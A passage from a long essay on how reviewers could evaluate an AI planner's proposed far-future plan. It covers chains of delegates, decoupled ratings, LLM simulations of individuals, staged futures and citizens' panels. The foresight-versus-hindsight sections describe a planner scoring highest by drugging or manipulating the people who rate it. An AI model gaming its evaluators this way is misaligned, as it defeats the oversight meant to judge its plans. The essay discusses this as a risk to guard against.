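For the forty-year plan, the chain would have about 14,600 links. On the first evening, the reviewer chooses between two versions of herself tomorrow, one who has slept well, read about the plan's first medical treatment and argued about it with a colleague, and one who has skimmed the same papers after a sleepless night. She picks the one who has slept. By link 1,000, in the third year, her delegate has friends who have taken the treatment and must decide whether she would trust a self who had taken it too. By link 5,000,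 nearly fourteen years in, the delegate has spent many weekends with her brother's household of forty, whose members share a few memories with one another, so she can judge whether a self who tried this once would still think clearly. By link 10,000, the delegate remembers several other people's childhoods, and by the end of the chain, the last delegate has a well-informed opinion about households of three hundred.

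The main attraction of the method is that no delegate has to judge anything much stranger than what she already knows. But each may make a small mistake about whom to trust, and the mistakes could add up. Christiano and colleagues think this risk is unavoidable, and that people already take it whenever they make choices that affect who they will be tomorrow. They add that future people will have better tools and many generations to work out what is good, so if those people can't do it, there is little hope that anyone can.

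The procedure also assumes that people will accept a world in which AI systems keep them safe but mostly wait for them to decide what they want. The forty-year plan goes ahead before they have decided. If the delegates live under the plan as it unfolds, the last delegate is a resident, so the lobotomy objection applies to her opinion. If they live in a world that has postponed the plan, it doesn't shape them, but they also never share a memory.

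Christiano (2012) had tried a more formal approach nine years earlier. *A formalization of indirect normativity* precisely defines a goal for an AI system, though he did not think it an adequate solution. *Indirect normativity* is Nick Bostrom's term for giving a system a goal by describing a process that would find it. In a later forum reply, *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano separated the proposal into two ideas. One was to define a mathematical model of a particular person as the simplest model that fits her observed responses. The other was to adopt whatever that person would decide in a favourable environment, with powerful computers and plenty of time. The AI system would only have to reason about the likely result of this process, not run it.

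Christiano came to worry that an AI system might be unable to reason about a definition this abstract, and that a person in such strange circumstances might reach conclusions that real people would reject. The 2021 delegates are people who could really exist, living ordinary lives under an AI system's protection.

### Judging from outside and from inside

In *foresight evaluation*, people judge a predicted outcome from outside it, before anyone carries out the plan. In hindsight evaluation, the people living in the outcome judge it, so a planner that searches for the plan they will rate highest can succeed, without lying, by making them easy to please. Even if the planner announced that the drinking water would contain a drug that makes people approve of everything, the plan would still get the highest score.

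Christiano and colleagues propose *decoupling*, in which people in one possible future evaluate a different one. Suppose the planner forecasts three futures: one where today's society continues, one where the forty-year plan goes ahead, and one where the drug goes into the water. It then predicts how people in each future would rate all three out of 10 after asking the planner whatever they like.

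| Judges living in | Rating of today's society | Rating of the forty-year plan | Rating of the drugged society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's society | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| The forty-year plan | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| The drugged society | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If people rate only their own future, the drugged society scores highest, with 9. If the reviewers exclude people's ratings of their own future and average the other two ratings in each column, today's society gets 6.5, the forty-year plan 7 and the drugged society 2. The drug makes people rate every future generously, so once their ratings of their own society are excluded, it no longer raises that society's score.

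Decoupling helps much less in choosing between today's society and the forty-year plan. The plan scores half a point higher, but only because its residents dislike today's society slightly more than people in today's society dislike the plan. People in today's society have never shared a memory, so they are no better placed to judge the plan than present-day reviewers. The plan's residents have shared memories, but the plan formed their tastes. Judges may have different preferences from everyone in the world they are judging, which Christiano and colleagues regard as a serious complication.

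A procedure that appears to use foresight can also end up relying on hindsight. A reviewer who finds the forecast for year forty bewildering may give up judging it herself and ask whether the residents seem happy. She also ends up relying on the residents' judgement if the forecast consists of their essays about their lives, because she then has little to go on except their opinions. She keeps more of the judgement for herself if she asks whom people eat with, what they quarrel about and what happens to those who leave.

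### The advertisement and the air

Even a careful chain of delegates could miss some kinds of manipulation. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. The marketer shows someone a ten-second advertisement. Five years later, after apparently normal reflection, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. She could inspect every step of her reasoning without finding anything wrong. An AI system that relied on her considered opinion would conclude that the advertisement had done her good.

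Their proposed defence doesn't require anyone to understand how the advertisement works. Before she saw it, she might have watched any of a great many others, and she had no strong preference among them. Suppose there were 1,000. After the marketer's advertisement, she would rate a world full of paperclips 10 out of 10, and after any of the others she would rate it 1. Her average rating over all these histories is

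(1 × 10 + 999 × 1) / 1,000 ≈ 1.01,

so the AI system should conclude that she would not want the paperclips. This works because manipulation is rare unless someone chooses their actions carefully to bring it about.

A reviewer could use the same method on the forty-year plan. Suppose 500 schedules for introducing its treatments look equally good to her, and residents stop minding the loss of privacy in only three of them. If the planner has proposed one of those three, she should not put much weight on the residents' approval. (The average still depends on which histories she includes, just as the verdict of an idealized self depended on how many reflections began with loneliness.)

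In another case from the same work, averaging gives the wrong answer. Suppose that people can breathe many kinds of air without immediate harm, but that most kinds slowly unbalance their minds, so gradually that an outsider could not tell anything had gone wrong. If the planner averages over 1,000 kinds of air, and people stay sane in only one, it will discount their sane conclusions as an outlier.

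In both cases, a person in one history disagrees with her counterparts in almost all the others, but the advertisement corrupted her in one case and ordinary air protected her in the other. Christiano and colleagues suggest trusting the average unless there is a good argument that one situation is most like the conditions people are adapted to. They warn against favouring a situation merely because it would have come about by default, since the default may include somebody else's manipulation.

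This rule is hard to apply to shared memory. People have always had private memories, and privacy may help them think independently, much as ordinary air keeps their brains working. If so, delegates should keep their memories private while they judge the plan, and reviewers should discount the opinions of everyone who has shared them. But if people can reason well without private memories, discounting those opinions would exclude the best witnesses for no reason. Someone has to find out which is true before deciding whose opinion counts.

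### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, who had warned that human values might stop working in very new situations, objected that a delegate might live in a future that the AI system considered extremely unlikely. A system can become powerful by predicting only likely futures, so it may never learn to predict what such a person would say. Christiano replied that he meant delegates very similar to the people who will really exist, and that he was scared of relying on very alien ones. A planner with reliable forecasts would avoid Dai's objection. But Christiano's reply raises a problem for the forty-year plan, which would make its later delegates fairly alien to anyone alive today.

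Dai also asked how to get the last delegate's opinion on what the present reviewer should do, since the delegate would be busy with her own life. The planner could predict what a copy of her would say in a virtual room after hearing about today's choice. But the copy would know it was not in the real world, and the new procedure was meant partly to avoid relying on people in such strange circumstances.

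Christiano would prefer to ask delegates only what they want for their own futures. If the planner finds it could not provide this, it goes back and considers a different earlier action. He conceded that this does not fully work, because a delegate might become wise enough to see that something in her past was a mistake, but realize that if she says so, the planner will choose a history in which she never exists. For example, a woman who met her husband in a household of three hundred would have a strong motive to say that the plan had gone well.

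Christiano does not expect people to recognize every attempt to manipulate them. He would rather have them decide beforehand what they want to be influenced by. But he accepts Dai's frequent point that people form their views in societies where others compete to persuade them. A reviewer who wants her delegates to hear from friends and newspapers will find it hard to let in arguments without also letting in manipulation.

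### Simulating people who exist

The chain of delegates relies on the planner to predict what particular people would say. We have assumed that it can, but existing systems give some idea of how difficult this is. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. The participants then answered General Social Survey questions on subjects such as politics, religion and family, took a personality test, and played games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, test and games.

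For each person, the researchers gave a language model the interview, the survey answers, or both, and told it to answer as that person would. They withheld the answers it had to predict and removed questions that closely overlapped with the interview. The table gives the share of survey questions on which each method matched the person's actual answer.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
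| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and survey | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing someone's age, sex, race and politics helped very little in predicting their answers. The interview and survey together closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's answers as well as they matched their own when asked again. A model trained further on other participants' answers reached 75.2 per cent.

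An earlier analysis of these interviews produced the well-known figure of 85 per cent, measured relative to people's own consistency. Measured the same way, the 72.8 per cent figure becomes about 92 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) treats the earlier result as the best evidence that AI can imitate a particular person, but only in a narrow part of what makes someone who they are. The result concerns answers to questionnaires and tasks, and the researchers did not follow people through changes in their lives.

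The simulations did worse when money was at stake. In games where people made choices such as how much to share with a stranger, the most detailed simulations were off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than the 0.28 error from assuming that everyone made the average choice. The simulated players behaved more like people who care only about their earnings than the real players did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when they have something to gain or lose.

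### Digital twins

A *digital twin* is a simulation built from one person's answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about themselves. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Their measure gives partial credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833.

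The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for simulations from 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for a language model with no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. So the hundreds of extra answers added almost nothing to accuracy. They helped more with telling people apart, since people's answers had a correlation of 0.20 with their twins' answers, compared with 0.15 for the demographic simulations. A correlation of 0.20 is still weak, about the same as that between height and intelligence.

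An earlier test of twins built from the same data had looked much better, with an accuracy of 0.72, or 0.88 relative to people's own consistency, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026). The lower correlations in the later work suggest that such figures can be misleading without a comparison. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality tests, where a model can have a low average error simply by staying close to the population average.

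Park and colleagues repeated some of Peng and colleagues' checks and got more encouraging results. Their richest simulations matched the real person on 73 per cent of questions, compared with 64 per cent for a simulation with no personal information, so they had captured something about the individual. It is hard to say how much simulation has improved, because the two studies used different questions and measures. But Peng and colleagues asked about many things the original questionnaires had not covered, and a reviewer who asks what her twin would think of shared memory needs it to extrapolate much further.

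Predicting a population is easier than predicting one person. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that forecasts how groups of Europeans will answer questions, without interviewing anyone. On new questions, its forecasts would have been exactly right if about 5 in every 100 people had changed their answers. For Claude Opus 5.5, which had seen a few examples, the figure was about 3 in 100. Reviewers could use such forecasts to estimate how a vote on the plan might go, but not to work out what any one of them would think.

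### Talking to a future self

Other researchers have simulated people's future selves. *Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024) studied 344 people aged 18 to 30. Some filled in a questionnaire about their lives and their hopes for age 60, uploaded a photograph for software to age, and chatted for at least ten minutes with a language model playing them at 60. Others talked to an ordinary chatbot, filled in the same questionnaire without a chat, or did neither.

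People who met a simulated future self felt more connected to who they would become, and their anxiety fell by 0.68 on a seven-point scale. Anxiety rose by 0.21 in a group that did not meet one. *Future You* (2025) describes a follow-up in which 92 people met simulated future selves presented in different ways.

None of this shows that the future selves were accurate. The software built them from the participants' hopes, and its instructions described each of them as successful in their career. Someone who wanted to teach biology in Boston would meet a retired biology teacher with a touching story about a struggling student. If a reviewer consulted a version of herself from year forty that was simulated this way, its answers would reflect her present wishes.

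Simulated future selves can also be persuasive. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 192 young adults about a real decision they were facing, such as whether to go to law school or medical school. People who talked to a future self who had taken one option became more likely to choose it. When they talked to one future self for each option, they shifted in both directions. Some also met a third future self, who had taken an option the software suggested, and more of them chose that option than in the group that only used their imagination.

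Poonsiriwong and colleagues call these characters "simulations, not prophecies". Even an accurate simulation could sway a reviewer unfairly if she met only the self who had lived under the plan, so she would also need to meet the self who had lived without it. If the two disagreed, she would learn what each life had led her to value, but she would still have to choose between them.

### A harder test

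A simulation's accuracy on today's survey questions is poor evidence that it could predict someone's judgement of a world they have never experienced. Park and colleagues estimate that participants directly stated the answers to about one survey question in ten during their interviews, and that the answers to about four in ten more could be inferred from what they said. If a participant mentions being a student, for example, the model can use general knowledge about students to infer that she probably has no supervisor at work. It has no comparable knowledge to draw on about how someone who loves her privacy would come to feel after ten years of sharing memories, because nobody has yet shared one directly with another person.

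There may also be no correct answer to predict. People's answers two weeks later are a useful benchmark when their opinions are fairly stable. If a reviewer has no settled preference, her simulated twin will still give a fluent answer, and it might even give the same answer on every run.

A better test would follow people through a large change. Researchers could interview 500 people who were about to emigrate or join a monastery, build a simulation of each, and seal its prediction of how that person would judge the new life two years later. Suppose 350 of them were glad they had gone. Someone who predicted that everyone would be glad would be right 70 per cent of the time, so the simulations would have to beat both that rate and the participants' own predictions. They would also have to identify many of the 150 who regretted it.

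Language models have read many accounts by emigrants and monks, so a stricter test would use an experience that no one had described before the model's training ended. Researchers could study the first users of a new technology, such as a brain implant, and compare the model's accuracy on new changes like this with its accuracy on familiar ones. If accuracy fell sharply as the changes became stranger, reviewers would have good reason not to trust the model's predictions about the forty-year plan.

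These tests measure how well a model predicts how people evaluate outcomes in hindsight. To test foresight, researchers could have the simulations predict how people would judge an unfamiliar proposal after studying it for six months, then let those people study it and compare their judgements with the predictions. This is closer to what a reviewer needs, and the proposal could be as strange as the forty-year plan because nobody has to live under it.

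### Simulations that might suffer

More accurate simulations would raise a moral problem. A language model imitating someone from 6,500 words of conversation is very far from a copy of her mind. But suppose the planner can find out whether people in the locked households would despair only by simulating one of them in great detail for forty years. If the simulation is conscious and does despair, somebody has spent forty years in despair, even if the reviewers then reject the plan. A planner that compared thousands of bad plans this way could cause more suffering than carrying out any one of them would.

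A forecast may not need to simulate people in detail. Christiano and colleagues expect an AI system to predict most features of possible worlds with rules of thumb, as a doctor can predict that an operation will hurt without simulating the patient. Reviewers could therefore tell the planner to use the least detailed forecast that answers their question. But they most need help with questions about what a new kind of life would be like, and these may be the hardest to answer without creating someone who lives it.

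## Letting reviewers see and feel a possible future

A planner can describe a household's dining hall without simulating anyone who eats there. Builders could then construct the hall, actors could play the residents, and a reviewer could spend an evening at one of the tables.

Futurists call this approach *experiential futures*. They use staged rooms, objects that seem to come from the future, role play and virtual reality to let people spend time in a scenario instead of reading about it. Candy (2010) grants in *The Futures of Everyday Life* that a page of text can describe the rise and fall of a civilization, but thinks such summaries lack human scale and the emotional impact that goes with it. For example, a reviewer who has read that households will have three hundred members may not have considered how noisy meals would be.

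### Four Hawaiis in a pineapple cannery

Stuart Candy and a fellow futurist, Jake Dunagan, tried this on a large scale for Hawaii 2050, a project in which the state legislature wanted the public to discuss the islands' future. About 530 people came to the opening event at a former pineapple cannery in Honolulu on 26 August 2006. Candy and Dunagan had worked with two improvisational theatre troupes to turn four rooms into four different versions of Hawaii in 2050. Each performance lasted up to half an hour and gave the visitors a part to play.

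In the first room, visitors played voters at a debate between two corporations running for governor. In the second, they played refugees from disappearing Pacific atolls. Uniformed guards showed them to their seats. After a propaganda film about a global economic collapse, the visitors swore allegiance to an army-controlled Hawaiian monarchy. The third room was a civic centre where visitors sat on artificial grass and began a compulsory course in skills such as making clothes from hemp.

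The fourth room, a clinic for altering human bodies and minds, came closest to the forty-year plan. In the scenario, a World Council had found that unaltered people were lowering the world's average happiness, so it offered to pay for the visitors' treatment. Actors playing satisfied customers described their own treatments. One had a device that gave him instant expertise in thousands of subjects, and another had green skin that let him live mostly on sunlight. Visitors heard something like the testimony of future residents, but the actors didn't know what living with these alterations would be like.

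Candy and Dunagan wanted visitors to find both good and bad things in every room. Hawaiians tended to like the idea of a green future based on traditional values, for example, so the compulsory course was meant to show them a possible cost. Each visitor went to two rooms, with a group discussion in between. James Dator, who directed the research centre behind the project, told the Honolulu Advertiser that the purpose was "to get you out of the present". That is a more modest aim than helping people decide whether to approve one of these futures.

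Of the visitors, 287 filled in an exit survey. The table shows how many agreed with each statement.

| Statement | Strongly agree | Agree somewhat |
|---|---|---|
| I learned useful information about Hawaii's future | 53.0% | 41.0% |
| The presentations and speakers offered new information and perspectives | 55.0% | 39.0% |
| Experiencing alternative futures was thought-provoking and motivates me to act | 60.1% | 34.1% |
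| I was able to express my opinions | 51.0% | 41.6% |

About 94 per cent of respondents agreed with the statement about the rooms, and just as many agreed with the one about the speakers, though more agreed strongly about the rooms. Candy also regrets that the statement combined provoking thought with motivating action. The survey recorded only what visitors thought of the event that day, so it could not show whether they judged the four futures better than people who had just read about them.

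The rooms affected some people. Candy (2016) recalled in *Ghosts of futures past* that one visitor was so disturbed by the military government's cynical use of Hawaiian culture that he interrupted the scene to argue. Candy found the political results of Hawaii 2050 underwhelming, though mostly for reasons that had little to do with the rooms.

### Starting from other people's ideas

The organizers of Hawaii 2050 wrote the scenarios themselves. Candy and the designer Kelly Kornet later described a method, *ethnographic experiential futures*, that starts with other people's ideas. Researchers first *map* these ideas, for instance by interviewing people about the futures they expect, hope for and fear. They may then *multiply* the futures by adding some that nobody mentioned. Next they *mediate* a future by turning it into objects or scenes and *mount* it somewhere people can encounter it. Finally,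 they map people's responses.

Kornet had already worked in this way with environmental activists from places such as Chemical Valley in Ontario, which has about 40 per cent of Canada's petrochemical industry. She made objects from the futures they described, including an industrial accident they feared and better enforcement of air and water rules. She then exhibited the objects in Toronto, where the activists and the public could respond.

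The activists' fears were informative because they knew a great deal about living beside a chemical plant. Reviewers of the forty-year plan could also say what they fear about households of three hundred people, and a designer could stage those fears, but the result would show only what people today imagine. To see anything stranger, reviewers would have to rely on the step that adds futures nobody mentioned, and the planner would have to supply those futures.

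### Scenarios in which morals change too

Visitors to a staged future judge it by the morals they already hold. *Technomoral scenarios* describe how morals might change along with a technology. According to a project description from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, scenarios tend to leave out disputes and often treat moral beliefs as if technology could not affect them.

*Exploring techno-moral change* (2009) proposes building such scenarios from the arguments that recur in debates about new technologies, using an obesity pill as its case. A writer might begin with critics who call the pill cheating and supporters who call it medicine, then ask what would happen once most people took it. They might stop admiring dieters, or start blaming anyone who stays fat. Swierstra (2015) argues that effects like these are morally ambiguous because technology and morality shape each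 other. People who judged the pill after it became common could be using different standards from those who judged it before.

Suppose a staged dinner under the forty-year plan includes a widow who keeps the memories of her husband to herself. Her neighbours treat her as people today might treat someone who hoarded food in a famine. To a visiting reviewer, they would look cruel. A technomoral scenario would explain how keeping a memory came to seem like hoarding, including who objected and what others said to persuade them. The reviewer would understand the neighbours better, but would still have to decide whether to agree with them.

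### Aged faces and retirement savings

Experiments on retirement saving give better evidence of what vivid images do, because they include people who did not see the image. In *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (2011), Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues suspected that people save too little because they feel little connection to the old people they will become, so they used software to make participants look older in photographs.

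In the first of four studies, 50 people in virtual-reality headsets saw themselves in a virtual mirror, either at their present age or at about 70. They then divided an imaginary $1,000 between a retirement fund and three other uses. Those who saw their older selves put an average of $172 into the fund, compared with $80 for the others. This difference was statistically significant only because the researchers tested for an effect in the direction they expected. In the second study, 21 people saw either their own aged face or another participant's. Those who saw their own made more patient choices about money, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

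The third study replaced the headsets with a website. Forty-two students used a slider to choose how much of their pay to save, while a photograph of their face changed expression. Some saw themselves at about 65, looking happier as their savings rose. Others saw their present face, which looked happier as they kept more of their pay. After the researchers excluded two extreme answers, students who saw their older face chose to save 6.76 per cent of their pay, and those who saw their present face chose 5.20 per cent. The students might have been moving the slider towards a smile, so in the last study the faces stayed neutral. The difference was similar among the 38 adults in the final sample, who chose 6.17 per cent if they saw their older face and 4.41 per cent if they saw their present one.

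The samples were small, the retirement choices were hypothetical, and the researchers did not measure how long the effect lasted. Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with real money in *Saving for retirement*. In August 2018 they sent messages to 48,853 people with retirement accounts in Mexico. Half received ordinary reminders to save, and half received invitations to take a selfie and see it aged. Of those invited, 28 per cent took a selfie.

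That month, 412 people in the selfie group (1.7 per cent) made a one-time contribution, compared with 355 (1.5 per cent) in the other group. But the researchers had announced in advance that they would look at whether people signed up for regular deposits and whether they made any voluntary contribution at all, and they found no significant effect on either. They decided only later to report one-time contributions separately, which makes the difference in those contributions less convincing.

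*Does enhancing the vividness in connection with the future self increase savings* describes a smaller trial with 415 customers of an investment firm. Messages about their future selves, some with an aged photograph, made customers more likely to say they intended to save, but the effect on how much they invested was modest and short-lived. Visitors who say a staged future has motivated them to act may likewise do little about it.

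The psychology behind these methods is also uncertain. FORRT's *To Know and to Care*, part of a database of replications, lists a failed 2026 replication of a study of spending. In the replication, reminding people what else they could do with their money made them less willing to buy something, but this effect did not depend on how connected they felt to their future selves. Candy's case for staged scenes rests partly on a different theory, that people think about distant times in abstract terms. According to FORRT's *The role of feasibility and desirability considerations in near and distant future*, four tests in 2026 found only limited evidence for this theory.

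Even a large effect would show only that an image had changed people's choices, not that it had improved them. In Mexico there is a separate reason to think people should save more, because Robalino and colleagues report that compulsory contributions alone will give workers less than 30 per cent of their former salary in retirement, compared with the usual benchmark of 75 per cent. There is no such benchmark for how much a reviewer should like shared memory. If an evening in a staged household raised approval of the forty-year plan from 40 to 60 per cent, nobody could tell from those figures whether the visitors had learned something or been swayed.

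### An evening in a household of three hundred

A reviewer could still learn a lot from an evening in the household, such as how loud the dining hall is, how long people wait for food and whether there is anywhere to be alone. Average mood and QALYs barely distinguished the locked households from the open ones, but she would be unlikely to miss the difference if she saw a guard turn a woman back at the gate.

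A reviewer could not learn what shared memory is like. A headset could show her a stranger's first day at school through the stranger's eyes, but she would remember it as a film she had watched. If Paul is right, she could not imagine the rest. Changed desires are equally hard to simulate. An actor can tell her that he never misses his privacy, and she can play a resident who feels the same way, but she will still want her own privacy afterward.

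An evening is also too short for habits to form, so the reviewer would react mostly to what was new, like the merchant on his single day in Boston. A scene also keeps her attention on the household more than living there would, so she should record her verdict again some weeks after her visit, when her attention has moved on. FoAM (2018), a group that creates immersive futures, recommends giving visitors somewhere to recover and talk because the experience can be intense and disorienting.

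Vivid details can also mislead reviewers, because, as Candy notes, added detail makes a scenario feel more plausible. Yet a future in which households eat together and sing before dinner cannot be more probable than one in which they eat together. Even if an accurate planner prevented this error by using only details it had forecast, whoever built a scene would still choose which tiny part of the world to show. Accurate scenes of a wedding and a funeral could leave visitors with opposite opinions of the same plan. Similarly, the researchers in the slider study influenced how much students saved by choosing which face to show them.

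AI could make this influence harder to detect. Visitors to the cannery could compare notes because everyone who entered a room saw the same performance. An AI-generated world could show each reviewer different scenes, with characters who knew what she cared about and could sway her, as simulated future selves have swayed young adults. Reviewers should therefore attend the same scenes, or at least be able to watch recordings of one another's.

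### Making a staged future more trustworthy

Reviewers could reduce the builder's influence by choosing scenes at random. Suppose that the planner forecasts every evening in a household, and one in ten is miserable. A builder who wanted the plan approved could leave all of these out. If reviewers instead picked ten evenings at random, the chance that at least one would be miserable is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65,

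and with thirty evenings it rises to 0.96. A random choice would still usually miss rare disasters, so reviewers should also ask to see the worst things that the planner forecasts.

They could also give the plan's supporters and opponents the same forecasts and budget, and have each side stage an evening. If visitors reacted very differently to the two evenings, they would learn how much their opinion depended on what each side chose to show. Another team should stage an evening in today's society with equal care. Otherwise reviewers might compare a lonely scene from the future with an idealized memory of their own lives.

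An experiment could show whether staged scenes improve people's judgement, which none of this would. Suppose researchers recruit, over several years, 300 people about to spend a winter at an Antarctic station. A third spend an evening in a replica of the station, a third read a booklet with the same facts, and the rest receive neither. Everyone then predicts, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much they will mind the noise, boredom and lack of privacy. Halfway through the winter, they report how much they do mind.

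If the visitors' predictions about noise were wrong by 1 point on average and the readers' by 2, the visitors would have learned something about noise from the replica. They might do no better than the readers on boredom, because an evening's visit can't reproduce four months of it. Researchers would also need to ask whether the winter had changed what people minded, since a wrong prediction might otherwise look like a fault in the replica. If visits helped with noise but not with boredom, reviewers would have reason to trust their reaction to the household's dining hall more than their reaction to an actor's account of sharing memories for forty years.

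## Asking panels of ordinary citizens

A reviewer who spends an evening in the dining hall has only her own reaction to judge by. Someone else at the table may have noticed something she missed, such as the lack of locks on the bedrooms. Since the 1980s, governments and researchers have tried to pool such judgements about new technologies by bringing ordinary people together, giving them time and information, and asking them to write down their conclusions.

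### Too early to know, too late to change

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma that has shaped the field since. According to Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argued that while people can still control a technology, they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives one reason for this, which is that groups with an interest in keeping the technology have grown up around it by then. For example, planners in 1900 could have designed cities that didn't depend on cars, but few people foresaw the traffic. By 1970 the traffic was obvious, but millions of people lived in suburbs they could reach only by car.

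An accurate planner would remove half of this dilemma, because reviewers would know the effects of the forty-year plan from the start. But they would face a similar dilemma about its value, because nobody knows what shared memory is worth while the plan is still easy to refuse. By the time people find out, the plan will have changed what they care about.

Lay panels were an attempt to involve the public while a technology was still easy to change. Fixdal (1997) summarizes the case for them, which is that scientific advice on policy is often uncertain and contested, so the people a decision affects should have a chance to criticize it. In the mid-1980s the Danish government created the Danish Board of Technology to carry out *technology assessment*, the study of what new technologies will do to society. According to Participedia, a database of public participation projects, the Board invented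 the *consensus conference* to involve citizens in this work.

### A Danish consensus conference

The Wilson Center's *Reinventing Technology Assessment* describes the procedure. The Board picks a topic that parliament will soon have to deal with, and appoints a steering committee that might include a scientist, an industry researcher and a trade unionist. The Board then advertises in newspapers or writes to a random sample of 2,000 people. Between 100 and 200 usually reply with a one-page letter about themselves. The Board selects about 15 respondents who roughly reflect the Danish population and have no special knowledge of the topic or interest in it.

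The panel meets for two preparatory weekends. On the first, its members discuss a background paper and start writing questions. The Board uses these questions to decide which experts to invite. On the second, the members read more and refine the questions. The experts then prepare answers in plain language.

The public part lasts four days and takes place in the Danish Parliament building. On the first day, each expert speaks for 20 to 30 minutes. On the second, the panel cross-examines the experts in front of an audience and then sends them away. It spends the rest of that day and all of the third writing a report of 15 to 30 pages on where its members agree and where they still differ. On the last day, the experts may correct only outright factual errors before the panel presents its report to the press.

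The rule about corrections lets experts settle the facts and leaves the panel to decide what to conclude from them, much as reviewers of the forty-year plan would want to divide the work. A 1992 panel on genetically engineered animals, for example, feared that patents would encourage people to treat animals as mere objects, and eventually to treat one another that way. But it saw no appreciable ecological danger in keeping engineered cows in a fenced field, which its members could easily picture because they had seen ordinary cows in fields.

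The Board avoids topics as broad as a national environmental strategy, and the forty-year plan is much broader. Reviewers could hold one conference on shared memory, another on ageing and a third on households of three hundred. But then no panel would judge the changes together, and whether people could bear living in such large households might depend on whether they share memories.

### Seventy-four Americans on human enhancement

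In March 2008 the US National Citizens' Technology Forum discussed technologies that might improve memory, lengthen life or connect brains to computers, a subject closer to the forty-year plan. Researchers at Arizona State University and North Carolina State University organized it at six sites, from New Hampshire to California. *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) reports that panellists first read a 61-page background document, which included fictional scenes of future technologies that scientists had checked for plausibility. They met at their own sites for a weekend, joined the other groups for nine two-hour online sessions, some of them with experts, and then met for a second weekend to write a report for each site. Of the 86 people who started, 74 finished and received $500 each.

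The organizers surveyed the panellists before and after.

| Panellists who | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks | 82% | 66% |
| felt hopeful about the technologies | 98% | 98% |
| felt worried about them | 65% | 80% |
| wanted to avoid technologies that interfere with natural human development | 39% | 53% |
| wanted the government to guarantee access if enhancements cost too much for the average American | 57% | 63% |

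On a second question about risks and benefits, the share expecting more benefit than risk hardly changed among panellists who had an opinion, from 51 per cent (23 out of 45) to 47 per cent (46 out of 97). The trend appears to be the opposite when all panellists are counted, because the share with no opinion fell from 55 per cent to 3. This allowed the share who thought the benefits would exceed the risks to rise from 23 to 46 per cent while the share who thought the reverse rose from 6 to 28 per cent.

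The answers to the two questions also seem inconsistent. Before the forum, 82 per cent were at least somewhat certain that the benefits would be greater, yet 55 per cent had no opinion on the matter. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37 per cent must have given both answers. Many panellists were probably forming their preferences during the forum, so it is hard to say whether the later answers were more accurate or just firmer.

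Panellists also rated five enhancements before and after their discussion. Beforehand they supported bionic eyes and were neutral about implants for communicating with other people or with computers, the closest of the five to shared memory. Afterwards they opposed both and supported only implants that would catch diseases before they became dangerous. They may have discovered a real danger in the communication implants, or an hour's discussion may have made the implants seem more sinister.

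The site reports mostly recommended ways of managing enhancement. All six groups worried about whether regulation would work and wanted better public information. Five wanted fair access and safety monitoring, and five wanted money spent on treating disease before enhancing healthy people. Four wanted privacy protections, and three wanted a right to refuse enhancement. Reviewers of the forty-year plan could use a similar list, but two people could agree on every item and still disagree about whether enhanced lives would be better.

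Some of the most detailed criticism came from people who had helped to run the forum. *Beyond Engagement Exercises* (Powell, Delborne and Colin, 2011) reports interviews with the panellists in Madison, Wisconsin, where Delborne had led the sessions. All 13 whose recordings survived had felt heard and comfortable in the face-to-face meetings, but only five said the same without qualification about the online ones. Many found the online meetings chaotic and thought the experts had not dealt with some of their main questions. Only one of the 13 firmly expected the report to have any effect. The interviewers had also run the face-to-face meetings, which may have made the panellists less critical of those meetings.

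Madison's panellists were also better educated than those elsewhere, and the forum as a whole was more liberal than the country. Hamlett and colleagues report that 41 per cent of panellists were liberal and 14 per cent conservative, compared with 25 and 36 per cent of Americans. Philbrick and Barandiaran (2009), in *The National Citizens' Technology Forum*, defend the forum as a proof of concept, showing that a consensus conference could work across three time zones and fit American political habits.

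### Panels on embryos and AI

In September 2022, a citizens' jury in Britain spent four days discussing whether the government should, under any circumstances, consider changing the law to allow the editing of human embryos for serious genetic conditions. Genetic Alliance UK, a group of patient organizations, recruited the jurors, according to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023). The companion *Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023) reports that the jury brought out patients' diverse perspectives, but that jurors did not take part on equal terms and found the work emotionally demanding. Jurors and expert speakers were only cautiously hopeful about influencing policy.

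A jury on embryo editing can hear patients describe the illnesses that editing might prevent, but a jury on shared memory would lack this kind of evidence.

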